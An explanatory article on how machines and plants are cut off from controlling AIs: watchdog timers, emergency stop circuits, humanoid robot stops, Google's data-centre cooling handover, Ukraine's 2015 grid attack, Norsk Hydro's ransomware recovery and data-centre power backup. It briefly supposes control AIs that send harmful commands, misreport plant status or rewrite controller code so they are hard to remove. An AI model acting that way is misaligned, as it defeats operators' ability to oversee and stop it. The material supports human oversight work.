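# Cutting a machine off from the AI that controls it: power and data disconnection, hardware kill switches, electromagnetic pulses and hydraulic controls

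## How a computer controls a machine, and where the control can be cut

People can stop a computer-controlled machine, or free it from the software that directs it, by cutting its power, disconnecting its data links, throwing a hardware switch, or damaging its electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. Such a pulse is a burst of electric and magnetic fields that drives stray currents through circuits. Engineers have long planned for the loss of power and signals, mostly because both happen by accident when cables break or grids fail. Someone may also cause these losses on purpose to disconnect a control AI, which is an AI system whose outputs set what a machine, a plant or other software does.

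The effect of cutting a machine off from its AI depends on where the connection is cut. The AI usually controls the machine through a network, a local computer, and a device that turns electricity, compressed air or oil pressure into motion. Each of these has its own energy supply, and several have memory, so the machine and the AI can each keep running for hours after the other has stopped.

### From the AI to the moving part

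The smallest unit of automatic control is a loop, which NIST, the US standards institute, describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Operational technology means computers that act on the physical world. In the loop, a sensor measures a property such as temperature or water level and sends the measurement to a controller. The controller compares it with a setpoint, the target value, and works out a correction. An actuator, such as a motor, valve or breaker, carries out the correction, and the sensor measures again. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes. In most factories and utilities the controller is a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged digital computer that keeps its instructions in its own memory.

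Large systems such as pipelines and water networks add a top layer, a control centre that may be far from the pumps and valves. In one example from NIST, the centre collects readings from its field sites at fixed intervals, such as every 5 or 60 seconds, and sends new setpoints when they need changing. The sites run themselves between messages, and many field devices are also programmed to act without instructions from the centre. An AI that controls a plant remotely typically works at this top layer, where it replaces the operator or an older supervisory program and sends setpoints down to the sites.

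| Link in the chain | Information it needs | Energy it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Control AI | Readings from the plant and a goal | Electricity for processors and their cooling |
| Network | Messages in an agreed format | Electricity at every router, switch and radio on the route |
| Controller | A setpoint, sensor readings and its stored program | A small electrical supply |
| Drive or valve control | A speed or a position | A small supply for its electronics, plus the full power that it meters out |
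| Actuator | None beyond the power that reaches it | Electric current, compressed air or oil under pressure |

A drive, in the fourth row, is the power electronics that feed an electric motor and set its speed. The bottom of the chain needs no information, because a plain motor turns whenever it gets current. If only the information is cut, energy keeps flowing and the machine does whatever the last working link makes it do. Once the energy is cut at the bottom, commands from higher up have no effect, unless the machine has its own stored energy, as some hydraulic systems do.

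### An AI on board and an AI at a distance

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partners in six other countries, sorts uses of AI by their level in the control chain. Some modern PLCs run small, pre-trained models for tasks such as spotting anomalies, balancing loads or maintaining a known safe state. Other predictive models use data from a whole site, mostly to advise staff. Large language models typically sit on the business network, sometimes with data exported from the plant. Timing partly explains this order, since AI systems may not meet the strict deadlines of a control loop and a cloud connection can add delay. The risk of delay is one reason CISA advises owners to limit an AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop.

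How to cut the AI off depends on where it runs. A remote AI controls the machine over a data link. Cutting that link ends its control, but the AI keeps running elsewhere and the machine keeps its local controller. An AI on board has no such link, so someone has to cut power to the computer it runs on. If the ordinary control program runs on the same computer, it stops too.

Some products fall in between. CISA notes that certain devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection to work, so an owner who thinks the AI runs on the device may depend on a supplier's cloud. The agencies want buyers to ask about this and to get control over when the AI features are on. They also want every AI-enabled process to be able to return to traditional automation or manual operation. CISA warns that staff who rely on AI can lose the skill of running the equipment by hand, so that skill has to be maintained.

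### Analog signals, digital signals and the watchdog

An analog signal carries a value as a physical quantity that varies continuously, such as air pressure in a tube or current in a wire. A common industrial form is the 4–20 milliampere loop. If *x* is the desired speed as a fraction of full speed, the current in milliamperes is

I = 4 + 16*x*,

so that half speed is 12 milliamperes and full speed is 20. Zero speed is 4 milliamperes. A reading of 0 is outside the scale altogether, and it points to a fault, such as a broken wire or a dead transmitter. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, recommends loops of this kind in its older guidance on control systems for hazardous plants, because an out-of-range current can raise an alarm and start a response that the designers chose beforehand.

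A digital signal carries the value as a number, coded in bits and packed into a message. One cable can carry many such values, and small disturbances do not alter them, but both ends need working electronics and a common protocol. The difference that matters most here is what remains afterwards. When an analog wire breaks, the current is gone. When digital messages stop, the last number is still in the receiver's memory, and the receiver will go on using it unless its program contains an instruction for silence. (A digital controller at the end of an analog wire can store an old reading too, so the contrast is one of tendency.)

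Machines usually handle a loss of messages with a watchdog timer, a clock that counts towards a limit. Each message resets it to zero, and if it reaches the limit, it triggers a fallback. ABB's ACSM1 motor drive starts the count when the link fails to update the message, and the owner can set the limit between 0.3 and 6553.5 seconds (about an hour and fifty minutes). If messages arrive once a minute, a limit of 0.3 seconds would trigger the fallback after each message, while a limit of an hour would leave the machine following its last command for an hour after messages stop.

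A watchdog of this kind detects silence and nothing else. An AI that sends a harmful setpoint punctually resets the clock each time.

### Failing safe and staying in operation

A lathe is safest when stopped, but an aircraft in flight has to keep working to stay safe. Engineers call a machine fail-safe if the loss of power or signal puts it in its safest state, and fail-operational if it keeps working after such a loss or after the failure of a component. HSE's *Electrical power systems* advises that hazardous installations should fail to a safe state when the electricity goes, but that in certain circumstances safety may depend on keeping it on. For example, a chemical reaction that gives off heat can run away if it is no longer stirred or cooled.

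The European Union's 2023 machinery regulation also treats cutting power as both a safeguard and a possible hazard. It requires a machine to cut the energy supply to the actuators concerned after a normal stop. But losing or regaining power or a network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. If power-assisted steering loses power, the vehicle must remain steerable for as long as it takes to stop, and lifting gear must not let its load fall freely when the supply fails.

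The two aims conflict, especially where someone may want to stop an AI deliberately. Batteries, a second network route and a duplicate controller keep a machine running through an intentional disconnection just as well as through an accident.

The standard stop circuit for a machine that is safe at standstill stops the machine when the circuit loses current. During normal operation, current flows through a coil, whose magnetic force holds a heavy switch closed, or a valve open, against a spring. Stop buttons and safety sensors sit in the same circuit. If any of them interrupts the current, the spring moves the switch or valve and the machine stops. Engineers call this de-energise to trip. Risknowlogy's *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety* lists loss of power, a failed cable, a failed controller and an interrupted signal as faults that automatically lead to the safe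 state. Because a broken wire stops the machine, the fault is noticed at once. In the opposite design, energise to trip, where current causes the stop, a broken wire may go unnoticed until someone presses the stop button and the machine fails to stop.

The process industries generally prefer to de-energise, according to the consultancy Kenexis. However, any loose connection can then halt production. In *Energise to trip?*, a set of slides for engineers, Foord and Howard describe the traditional choice as one between safety, which favours de-energising, and availability, which favours energising. They found very little published guidance on how to choose, and suggested that the profession might take the principle for granted.

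Cutting the current cannot free a jammed valve or separate switch contacts that have welded together, and HSE describes actuators as frequently the most unreliable part of the tripping process. HSE is also wary of sending a stop command through programmable motor controls, whose failures are hard to predict. It notes that the trip signal can normally act directly on the final contactor, the heavy switch that feeds the motor. A stop that works this way does not depend on any higher-level software, including an AI.

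### One pump, three cuts

Suppose a remote AI sets the speed of a pump that fills a water tank. Its commands travel over the internet to a PLC in the pump house, which passes them to the drive that powers the pump's motor. The tank holds 10,000 litres and is half full. Households draw 80 litres a minute, and the AI has just set the pump to 60% of full speed, which delivers 100 litres a minute. At these rates, the tank gains 20 litres a minute.

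The machine's builders can prepare for a lost signal in two ways. Under a "hold last value" design, each device keeps the last command it received. Under a "return to safe value" design, each device has a watchdog timer and a stored fallback, which the builders have set to zero speed because they are worried about flooding.

Someone now cuts the data link between the AI and the PLC. Under "hold last value", the pump continues at 60% and the tank overflows after 250 minutes. Under "return to safe value", the PLC sets the pump speed to zero when the timer runs out, and the tank is empty about 62 minutes later. Zero is the safer value only if a flood is worse than a dry tap, which the builders had to decide in advance. They could have avoided much of this dilemma by having the AI send a target water level instead of a pump speed, because the PLC could then have kept adjusting the pump using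 its own level sensor.

If the cut removes the PLC's power instead, and the drive has a separate supply, the PLC's fallback program can't run and the result depends on the drive's settings. Under "hold last value" the pump keeps running at 60%, with neither the AI nor the PLC controlling it. Under "return to safe value" the drive's own timer brings the speed to zero. According to the copy of its manual on ManualsHive, ABB's ACS580 drive can respond to a break in communication by taking no action, tripping and coasting to a stop, holding the speed at which it was running, or going to a preset safe speed. ABB warns owners who choose to hold the speed to make sure that it is safe to continue. If the motor can receive current only while the PLC keeps a contactor's coil energised, the contactor opens when the PLC loses power, and the pump stops under either setting.

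Cutting the motor's power makes the pump coast to a stop in both designs, even if the PLC still holds a command for 60% and the AI is still sending new ones. When the power returns, a system that held its last value may start pumping at once, possibly while a mechanic is working on it, which is why the European rules forbid an unexpected start after an interruption. A system that went back to zero stays off until it receives a new command.

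In this example, a caretaker with a key to the pump house can make any of the three cuts, but the company that runs the AI can only stop sending commands, and under "hold last value" that leaves the pump running. To know what a disconnection achieved, one has to know what was cut, what kept running and for how long, and who could make the cut.

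## The emergency stop button on factory machines and robots

The emergency stop button, a red mushroom-shaped knob on a yellow background, is the most familiar hardware kill switch. On most factory machines, anyone within arm's reach can press it to stop the motors. The machine can then no longer move, but its computers and any control AI normally keep running.

### From the button to the brake

The emergency stop button on a typical robot arm has two electrical contacts behind it, each in its own loop of wire. While the arm works, a small current flows through both loops to a safety relay, a device in the control cabinet that reacts to a break in either loop. Pressing the button mechanically forces both contacts apart and latches the button down, so the contacts stay open after the person lets go.

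A break in either loop makes the safety relay drop out, which means its output contacts spring open. Engineers call the loops channels. They fit two so that a single fault, such as a crushed cable that lets current bypass the button, doesn't make the button useless. Loss of current in either channel stops the machine, as it does in the simple circuit with a coil and a spring.

The relay's outputs connect to the "safe torque off" input on each motor's drive. A drive makes a motor turn by switching transistors on and off thousands of times a second, in a pattern that produces a rotating magnetic field. Safe torque off blocks the switching pulses. Without them the field collapses and the motor cannot produce torque, even if the drive's processor is still calculating a speed for it. The drive may stay live, so an electrician still has to open the main switch and lock it before working on the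 motor.

The brakes close last. In each one, an electromagnet holds back a spring. When the stop circuit cuts the magnet's current, the spring presses on a friction disc and clamps the joint.

The machine's main computer is not part of this chain. It runs a long program that people revise often, and a fault in that program may be the reason someone pressed the button. Engineers can list nearly every way a relay and two wires can fail, which is impossible for a large program. The computer usually receives a signal that the button was pressed, but the stop does not depend on a reply. Kollmorgen's *Stop and emergency stop function*, a drive maker's guide, calls for the stop to signal its status to the control logic where applicable.

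Many newer machines replace the relay with a safety PLC, which typically has duplicate processors that check each other and a short program that engineers keep separate from the production software. An emergency stop can therefore rely on software, provided that the software is independent of whatever directs the machine. If the AI can alter the software that reads the button, the button does not count as a hardware switch.

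### The three stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops by what happens to the motors' power.

| Category | Power to the motors | Effect | Allowed as an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once | The machine coasts, or its brakes clamp | Yes |
| 1 | Kept on for braking, then cut | The motors slow the machine under control | Yes |
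| 2 | Kept on throughout | The machine halts and its motors hold position | No |

Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, calls category 0 an uncontrolled stop because nothing controls how the machine slows down once its power is gone. In drive makers' terms, safe torque off alone gives a category 0 stop. The safe stop 1 function gives a category 1 stop, according to SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1*. Category 2 suits a pause in production, but the sensor maker wenglor's *Stop Category* rules it out for dangerous situations because a motor that still has power can still move.

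On ABB's IRC5 robot controller, the two emergency stop categories are close in practice. A category 0 stop immediately removes power in the drive units. A category 1 stop uses the motors as brakes and removes the power after about a second, according to *Protective stop and emergency stop*, a page of the controller's manual on ManualsLib. During that second the arm usually follows a smoother path and there is less strain on its gears, but the stop depends on drives that still work. If category 0 and category 1 commands arrive together, Kollmorgen gives priority to category 0.

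A companion standard, ISO 13850 (*Safety of machinery*, 2015), covers the emergency stop function on machines powered by any kind of energy, except hand-held machines and those on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. The stop must be available at all times and override every other function. A single human action must be enough to trigger it, and the stop command must remain in force until someone resets it by hand. The reset may permit a restart but must not cause one, which keeps a robot arm from immediately acting on a command that an AI sent during the stop.

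ISO 13850 treats the emergency stop button as a backup to fences and sensors, never as a replacement for them, partly because of distance.

### How far an arm moves after the press

Suppose that the tip of a robot arm is moving at 2 metres a second when someone presses the button. The circuit takes 0.1 seconds to act, during which the arm keeps its full speed, and the brakes then slow it by 5 metres per second every second. With *v* for speed, *t* for the delay and *a* for the deceleration, the stopping distance is

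d = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 2 × 0.1 + 2²/(2 × 5) = 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 metres.

The arm stops half a second after the press. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so an arm moving at half the speed brakes in only 0.1 metres and travels 0.2 metres in total after the press.

Braking makes much more difference than a quick circuit does. Suppose a heavy roller's surface also moves at 2 metres a second, but the roller has no brake and friction slows it by only 0.5 metres per second every second. After the same 0.1-second delay, a category 0 stop leaves the roller turning for another four seconds, while 4 more metres of surface go by. A category 1 stop, in which the motor does the braking, would be far safer. Schneider Electric tells users of its drives, in a page of warnings called *Definitions*, to keep everyone out of the zone of operation until the machine has coasted to a halt.

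The formula starts when the button is pressed, so it leaves out the time a person needs to see the danger and reach the button. If that takes one second, the arm travels another 2 metres, more than three times its stopping distance. Factories therefore surround fast robots with light beams and gate switches that trigger similar safety circuits automatically. The ABB controller has separate protective inputs for such sensors.

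### Welded contacts, hanging loads and trapped air

Many machines, especially older ones, have no safe torque off input, so the safety relay opens the motor's contactor instead. A surge of current can weld the contactor's metal surfaces together, and then the motor keeps running even though the button and the relay have both worked.

Designers guard against this by putting two contactors in series, so that either can interrupt the current alone. Each has an auxiliary contact, mechanically linked to the main contacts, that cannot close while they are stuck closed. The safety relay will reset only if both auxiliary contacts have closed. If one contactor welds, the other stops the machine, which will not start again until someone has replaced the faulty part.

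If each contactor had a one in 10,000 chance of sticking on a given press, and the failures were independent, both would stick once in 100 million presses. The failures are not fully independent, however, because one short circuit can send the same surge through both contactors. The check also works only when the contactors open and close, so on a line that runs for months without a stop, one contactor can stay welded unnoticed, leaving only the other to stop the motor. Two channels also do not help if the contact block has come loose from the back of the button. The contacts then stay closed even when someone presses the button, and regular test presses are the usual way to find this fault.

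A working stop circuit can still cause harm if the machine is holding up a load. Once the motor's torque is gone, the load falls freely until the brake starts to grip. If that takes 0.1 seconds, the load drops about 5 centimetres and reaches a speed of about a metre a second. Designers of hoists and vertical axes therefore often keep the motor's torque on until the brake is holding. Cutting the current to an electromagnet that carries scrap steel would drop the load, which the European rules on lifting gear forbid.

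Compressed air can stay under pressure in a machine after the electricity is cut. A cylinder with air trapped inside can jump when a mechanic clears the jam that was blocking it, and hydraulic systems can keep oil under pressure in accumulators. Engineers often add a valve that vents the air when the current is cut. Venting may release a clamp or lower a load that the air was holding up, so they have to decide for each cylinder whether to vent the air or lock it in.

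### Stopping by radio

A mobile crane or a walking robot cannot trail a stop cable, so its operator carries a radio transmitter with a stop button. The transmitter sends a coded message many times a second until someone presses the button. A receiver on the machine acts as a watchdog timer with a very short limit, opening the stop circuit when the messages stop arriving. Interference, a flat battery or walking out of range therefore also stops the machine, which is a nuisance on a crane but usually safe. A switched-off transmitter is also dangerous because it looks like a working one to a person who grabs it in an emergency. ISO 13850 requires measures to prevent that confusion.

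Losing a communication link can make a two-legged robot fall. The American company Agility Robotics makes Digit, a humanoid robot for warehouses and factories. According to the company's *Built for the Real World*, the third generation of Digit at first had only a remote emergency stop. Engineers then added a safety controller separate from the robot, which created a new hazard because Digit would fall when communication between the two failed.

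### Robots that fall when the power goes

A robot arm bolted to the floor is usually safe once it has no power. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* contrasts it with a humanoid, which stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), and if one loses power, "it can fall over and crush you," safety engineer Michele Silva says in Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*. The newest Digit weighs 129 kilograms. A fall that lowers its centre of mass by 0.8 metres releases about 1,000 joules, even with the power off.

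Agility moved the safety controller on board, using a safety PLC separate from the main control system, and gave Digit a category 1 stop. When someone presses the button, the motors stay powered long enough for the robot to come to rest without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The robot makes the same controlled stop if it loses communication. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* reports that the PLC's safety functions meet performance level d, the second highest of five reliability grades, which allows an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation.

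A gentle stop requires something to keep balancing the robot until it has sat down or locked its legs. If the balancing software is malfunctioning, the safety PLC can only cut the power and let the robot drop. An emergency stop on a legged machine therefore depends on working control software for a moment longer than one on an arm does, and fences remain the more reliable protection. Every Digit that Agility has deployed works behind barriers. The company's chief executive told ITPro, in *Can robots work safely alongside humans?*, that no humanoid was certified to operate outside a protected area.

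No international safety standard for such machines exists yet. ISO 25785-1 is to cover industrial mobile robots, on legs or wheels, that need active control to stay balanced. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, an early stage. In September the committee was still reviewing it, and 89 member countries had yet to vote on it, according to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*. Carole Franklin, who directs standards work at the American trade association A3, gave a target publication date of about May 2028 in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026). The standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it will not cover humanoids in homes or shops.

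Makers are trying different ways to make a loss of balance less dangerous. The German company Neura Robotics makes an 80-kilogram humanoid that tries to recover its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself instead of toppling, according to its founder in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Dexmate, a Californian company, replaces legs with a wheeled base that holds the battery and electronics, which keeps the weight low. Agility's Digit 5, due to reach its first customers in the first half of 2027, is supposed to make a hard stop less necessary. Its sensors and AI detect people, and a separate safety controller makes it stop or sit down if someone comes too close, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. Sitting down removes most of the height from which it could fall. But unlike a fence or a button, this protection depends on the robot detecting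 the person first. These are the makers' own descriptions, and independent results are still needed to show how well the methods work around people.

### The escalator at Davis station

An escalator is mechanically much simpler than a humanoid, and stopping one takes no training or permission. Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station, near Boston. The steps caught his clothing, and his shirt tightened around his throat. According to *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), surveillance video shows riders going past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them. A transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

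Two riders tried to help, pulling at him briefly before moving on. About a dozen people had walked by when a passer-by called the emergency services roughly 18 minutes after the fall, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the button was faulty. Someone had to press it, and the people who could have done so may not have noticed it or known that they were allowed to use it. In a statement printed in The Nightly's *Escalator accident*, the transit authority, the MBTA, later reminded the public that anyone can press the red button at the top or bottom of an escalator. In June the fire department of neighbouring Cambridge advised riders to note the buttons before stepping on, in the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026).

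Because anyone can press the button, a prankster can too, and Perez points out that a sudden stop can injure the people on the steps. Restricting it to staff would prevent such pranks, but a rescue would then have to wait for an employee to arrive. At the end of July another rider fell at Davis station and the escalator caught their clothing. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reported that this time the person just ahead pressed the stop button, and the rider suffered a hand injury.

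## Taking an AI off a plant's controls: Google's cooling system

A data centre's cooling plant has to keep running, so a useful emergency stop takes the AI off the controls and leaves the pumps and fans on. Google described such an arrangement in 2018, when it let an AI control the cooling of several data centres directly. Staff could end the AI's control at any time, and ordinary automatic controls on site would take over.

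### A new decision every five minutes

Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat. Water and air carry the heat to chillers, which are large refrigeration machines, and to cooling towers. The settings of each pump, fan and chiller affect how hard the others have to work. In 2016 Google and DeepMind, an AI company with the same owner, developed an AI system that recommended settings for operators to review and apply. The recommendations cut the cooling systems' energy use by around 40%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). But operators found that applying them took too much effort, so Google connected the AI to the controls.

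Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe a cycle that ran every five minutes:

1. An AI in the cloud collected a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors.
2. Its neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The AI discarded actions that broke its safety limits or in which it had low confidence, and chose the ones that would use the least energy.
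4. The control system at the data centre checked the chosen actions against its own limits and then carried them out.

If the local limits allow chilled water between 6 and 14 degrees Celsius and a faulty sensor leads the AI to request 3 degrees, the local system rejects the request. But it would accept a request for 14 degrees on a hot afternoon, even if the servers then slowly overheated, so the results also need monitoring. Google's system monitored the plant continuously. If the AI violated the safety constraints, control passed automatically to what Gamble and Gao call a neutral state, and the transfer was smooth to prevent sudden changes.

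When operators chose to leave AI control, the plant went back to the kind of on-site rules that most automated plants use, such as starting a second chiller when the first is nearly fully loaded. Gamble and Gao list constant communication between the cloud and the plant as another safeguard, but do not explain what the plant did if the link failed. An on-site watchdog timer could have switched the plant to the same rules. Without one, the AI's last settings might have stayed in force.

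At first the AI used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than the plants had used before, and after nine months it used about 30% less. These are Google's own figures from 2017 and 2018, and they may not be comparable with the 40% for the earlier recommendations. Gamble and Gao acknowledge that they deliberately kept the AI within a narrow range, giving up some savings for safety.

Most of the industrial uses that CISA and its partners listed at the end of 2025 give an AI less authority than Google's had in 2018. Apart from the small models inside some PLCs, the AI in their examples mostly advises staff, for instance on when a machine will need maintenance. The list is only a set of examples, so it does not show how many plants let an AI control equipment directly. The agencies expected suppliers to offer more devices whose AI can modify the controls.

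### Why the cooling AI was easy to remove

Google's AI chose new actions only every five minutes, and in a plant of this kind local controllers hold temperatures and pressures steady in between. Without the AI, someone or something else must choose the setpoints. The ordinary rules can do that, but less efficiently.

Switching off the AI's control increases the cooling plant's electricity use. If the AI saves 30%, a plant that draws 700 kilowatts under its control will draw 1,000 kilowatts under the old rules, an increase of 43%. If the owner has used the saved power to run more servers on the same electrical supply, the site may no longer have enough power to go back to the old rules.

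Fallback rules can also go out of date. Suppose the owner replaces two chillers while the AI is in charge. The AI can learn from the new machines' data, but the fallback rules still switch chillers on and off at thresholds engineers chose for the old machines. Nobody may notice until someone turns the AI off. Running the plant on its ordinary rules for a day every few months would expose the problem and give the staff practice, though the electricity bill would be higher on those days.

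Water also gives the staff time. In a plant that removes 1,000 kilowatts of heat and holds 50,000 litres of water in its pipes and tanks, the water would warm by only about 0.3 degrees a minute if every chiller stopped, or 3 degrees in ten minutes. A two-legged robot has far less time. If it loses its balance control and its lean doubles every 0.3 seconds, a lean of 1 millimetre becomes about a metre in three seconds, which is too fast for a person to take over by hand. Builders can remove an AI that balances a machine only if another computer is already running and can take over the balancing.

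An AI that can rewrite a controller's program is also harder to remove because its edits remain in the controller after someone cuts the link, and engineers have to restore an earlier version. Google's AI sent actions for the local system to check, so the on-site rules were still there when operators wanted them. CISA advises owners to define a known good state for the plant, so they can tell when to restore it from a backup. Where an AI updates control logic, the agencies want safety thresholds or other checks that bring in a human.

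### Ukraine's substations in December 2015

Google's operators could choose a quiet moment to turn the AI off. Two cyberattacks show what happens when a company has to stop using its central computers without warning. Neither attack involved an AI, but both forced staff to run equipment without the computers from which a remote AI would control it.

At about 3:30 p.m. on 23 December 2015, operators at a Ukrainian electricity distributor saw the cursors on their screens move by themselves and open circuit breakers at substations. Attackers struck two other distributors within about half an hour. Across the three companies, they opened breakers at more than 50 substations and cut power to about 225,000 customers, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022).

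An open breaker stays open until someone or something closes it, so shutting the attackers out could not by itself restore the power. The attackers had also made remote repair difficult. They overwrote the built-in software of the converters that carried commands from control centres to the breakers. They also wiped computers, flooded one company's call centre with calls, and scheduled the backup power units for servers and telephones to shut down.

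The companies took their control systems offline and sent engineers to operate the substations by hand. Insurance Journal (2016) reported that this in effect disconnected the infected computers from the grid. One company's 30 affected substations were off for three hours, according to *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), a joint study by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre. Idaho National Laboratory says restoring power across all three companies took six hours.

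SANS and E-ISAC rate the effect on Ukraine's power system as a whole as low, because the outage was short and reached a small share of the country's customers. The companies took much longer to recover. According to Idaho National Laboratory, more than two months later they still could not operate the breakers remotely and were running the substations manually. ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, interviewed staff for its report *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) but gave no estimate of the cost.

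The manual fallback worked because people could still operate the equipment on site and the companies had engineers to send. A distributor with as many substations but fewer trained crews would probably have needed longer. SANS and E-ISAC recommend that companies rehearse cutting off remote access quickly and separating control systems safely from other networks. Cutting off remote access sooner could have kept some breakers closed.

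ICS-CERT also wants companies to have and practise plans for running or shutting down a process after a breach. The plans should assume that the control system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process." Companies could make the same assumption when planning for a misbehaving control AI. Its screens and reports may also be wrong, so staff would need gauges or other sensors that do not depend on it.

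### Norsk Hydro's plants in March 2019

On 19 March 2019, ransomware spread through the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company. Ransomware encrypts files so that attackers can demand payment to unlock them. The company's IT staff shut down the network and servers, and Hydro isolated all its plants and switched to manual operation as far as possible.

The attack affected all 35,000 employees in 40 countries, and production lines stopped at some of the company's 170 plants, according to Briggs (2019), in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, an article published by Microsoft, which helped with the recovery. The disruption varied greatly from one part of the business to another. The company's statement on the day of the attack and Hydro's *Update on cyber attack April 12* (2019) give the following picture:

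| Business area | On the day of the attack | After three and a half weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Normal | Normal |
| Bauxite and alumina | Normal | Normal |
| Primary metal | Normal, with more manual work in Norway | Normal, with more manual work |
| Rolled products | Production problems; several plants in this area and the next stopped | Normal, with more manual work |
| Extruded solutions | See above | 85–90% of normal value creation, with many workarounds |

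The primary metal business has to run its potlines, the rows of cells that produce molten aluminium, 24 hours a day. It switched them to manual mode, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Norsk Hydro ransomware attack is severe but all too common* (2019). The worst affected were the extrusion plants, which push heated aluminium through shaped openings to make products such as window frames. Hydro blamed the stoppages on being unable to connect to its production systems. One likely reason extrusion suffered more is that a smelter makes much the same metal every day, while an extrusion plant needs new instructions for each customer's order.

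Two days after the attack, the extrusion business was running at about half capacity and supplying customers from stock, according to Argus' *Hydro extruding still hobbled by cyber attacks* (2019). After five weeks it had reached about 85% of normal output, its head said in Process Engineering's *Hydro says business on course after cyber-attack* (2019).

Briggs writes that staff at the plants completed orders in the meantime by working with pen and paper and searching through printed documents, and that retired employees who knew the old paper system volunteered to come back. Their help was useful to Hydro in 2019, but a company cannot count on such help for long, because each year fewer people remember how the plant ran before the computers.

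Hydro cut data links and kept the machines' power on where it could. Its head of media relations, Halvor Molland, told Briggs that an uncontrolled loss of power to heavy machinery could cause severe accidents and that sudden stoppages could release pollution. On the day of the attack, the company reported no safety-related incidents.

Hydro's *Operational and market update, first quarter 2019* (2019) put the cost of the attack at 400–450 million Norwegian kroner for that quarter, which ended less than two weeks after the attack. Hydro later estimated 650–750 million for the full year, and its *Cyber attack* summary, last updated in October 2020, gives a total of around 800 million, or roughly 85 million US dollars at the exchange rates of early 2020. The total includes lost production and thousands of damaged computers, so isolating the plants accounts for only part of it.

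Manual operation also did little to help with office work. Billing and reporting fell behind, and Hydro postponed its full first-quarter results to June. A company that removes only a control AI, and keeps its order systems and networks, should fare better than Hydro. But if the same network carries both the AI's commands and the orders, disconnecting it to stop the AI also stops the orders.

### What US and allied agencies ask of plant owners

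Voluntary guidance that CISA and its partners published on 3 December 2025 recommends that owners treat an AI's failure as a new way the plant can fail, and add instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI to their safety and incident procedures. It also recommends setting thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's performance falls below an acceptable level. For a cooling plant, the threshold might be a server room that stays 2 degrees too warm for ten minutes.

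The agencies urge particular caution with an AI that directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before operators know about it. They also write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plants. Using a cooling AI like Google's could be consistent with that advice if the limits and the emergency shutdown stayed in separate, simpler controls.

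The guidance's preferred arrangement is for the plant to send data out to an AI that has no permanent access back in. This suits an AI that forecasts faults or gives advice, but one that sets the cooling needs a return path for its commands. To close every such path, the owner has to know about all of them, including any that a supplier uses for maintenance.

CISA recommends giving staff clear written procedures and training in how to check an AI's output by other means, such as separate temperature sensors, vibration or voltage readings, and their own senses. Staff should also know what to do when the output is wrong. In a cooling plant, they would need to know how to leave AI control, which readings to watch afterwards, and how to start a chiller by hand if the ordinary rules also fail.

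## Cutting the power to a data centre: Strasbourg in 2021 and Virginia in 2026

Google's operators could take the AI off the cooling plant's controls, but the AI kept running in the cloud. To stop it there, someone would have to cut the electricity to its servers. That is difficult because engineers design data centres to keep working when the grid fails.

In March 2021, firefighters in Strasbourg waited more than an hour for the power to go off in a burning data centre. In July 2026, data centres in Virginia suddenly switched about 3,800 megawatts of demand from the grid to their own batteries and generators.

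### From the grid to the server

A large data centre takes high-voltage electricity from the grid, often over two separate lines. Transformers lower the voltage, and switchgear, a set of heavy circuit breakers, divides the current among the buildings. Backup generators, usually diesel, also connect to the switchgear. The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which combines batteries and power electronics. A distribution unit then divides it among the racks, the tall cabinets that hold the servers.

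The UPS is needed because a server's own power supply can bridge a gap of only about 10 to 20 milliseconds, while a diesel generator takes several seconds to start. BEA-RI's *Rapport d’enquête sur l’incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), the French industrial accident investigator's report on the Strasbourg fire, describes two ways of running a UPS. In the first, the UPS converts all incoming current to direct current, which keeps the batteries charged, and then back to clean alternating current for the servers. If the grid fails, the batteries supply the second conversion without interrupting power to the servers. In the second, the UPS passes grid power straight through as long as its quality is good.

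NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, reviewed a 2024 incident in *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. According to the review, a central UPS typically supplies 2 to 5 megawatts. Some owners instead put 3-to-4-kilowatt units in the racks. Others use a heavy flywheel to keep a generator turning until a clutch connects a diesel engine.

| Where someone cuts the supply | What happens next | How long the servers run |
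|---|---|---|
| Grid feed | Batteries take over and generators start | Until the fuel runs out, often days |
| Grid feed, with the generators disabled | Batteries take over alone | Minutes |
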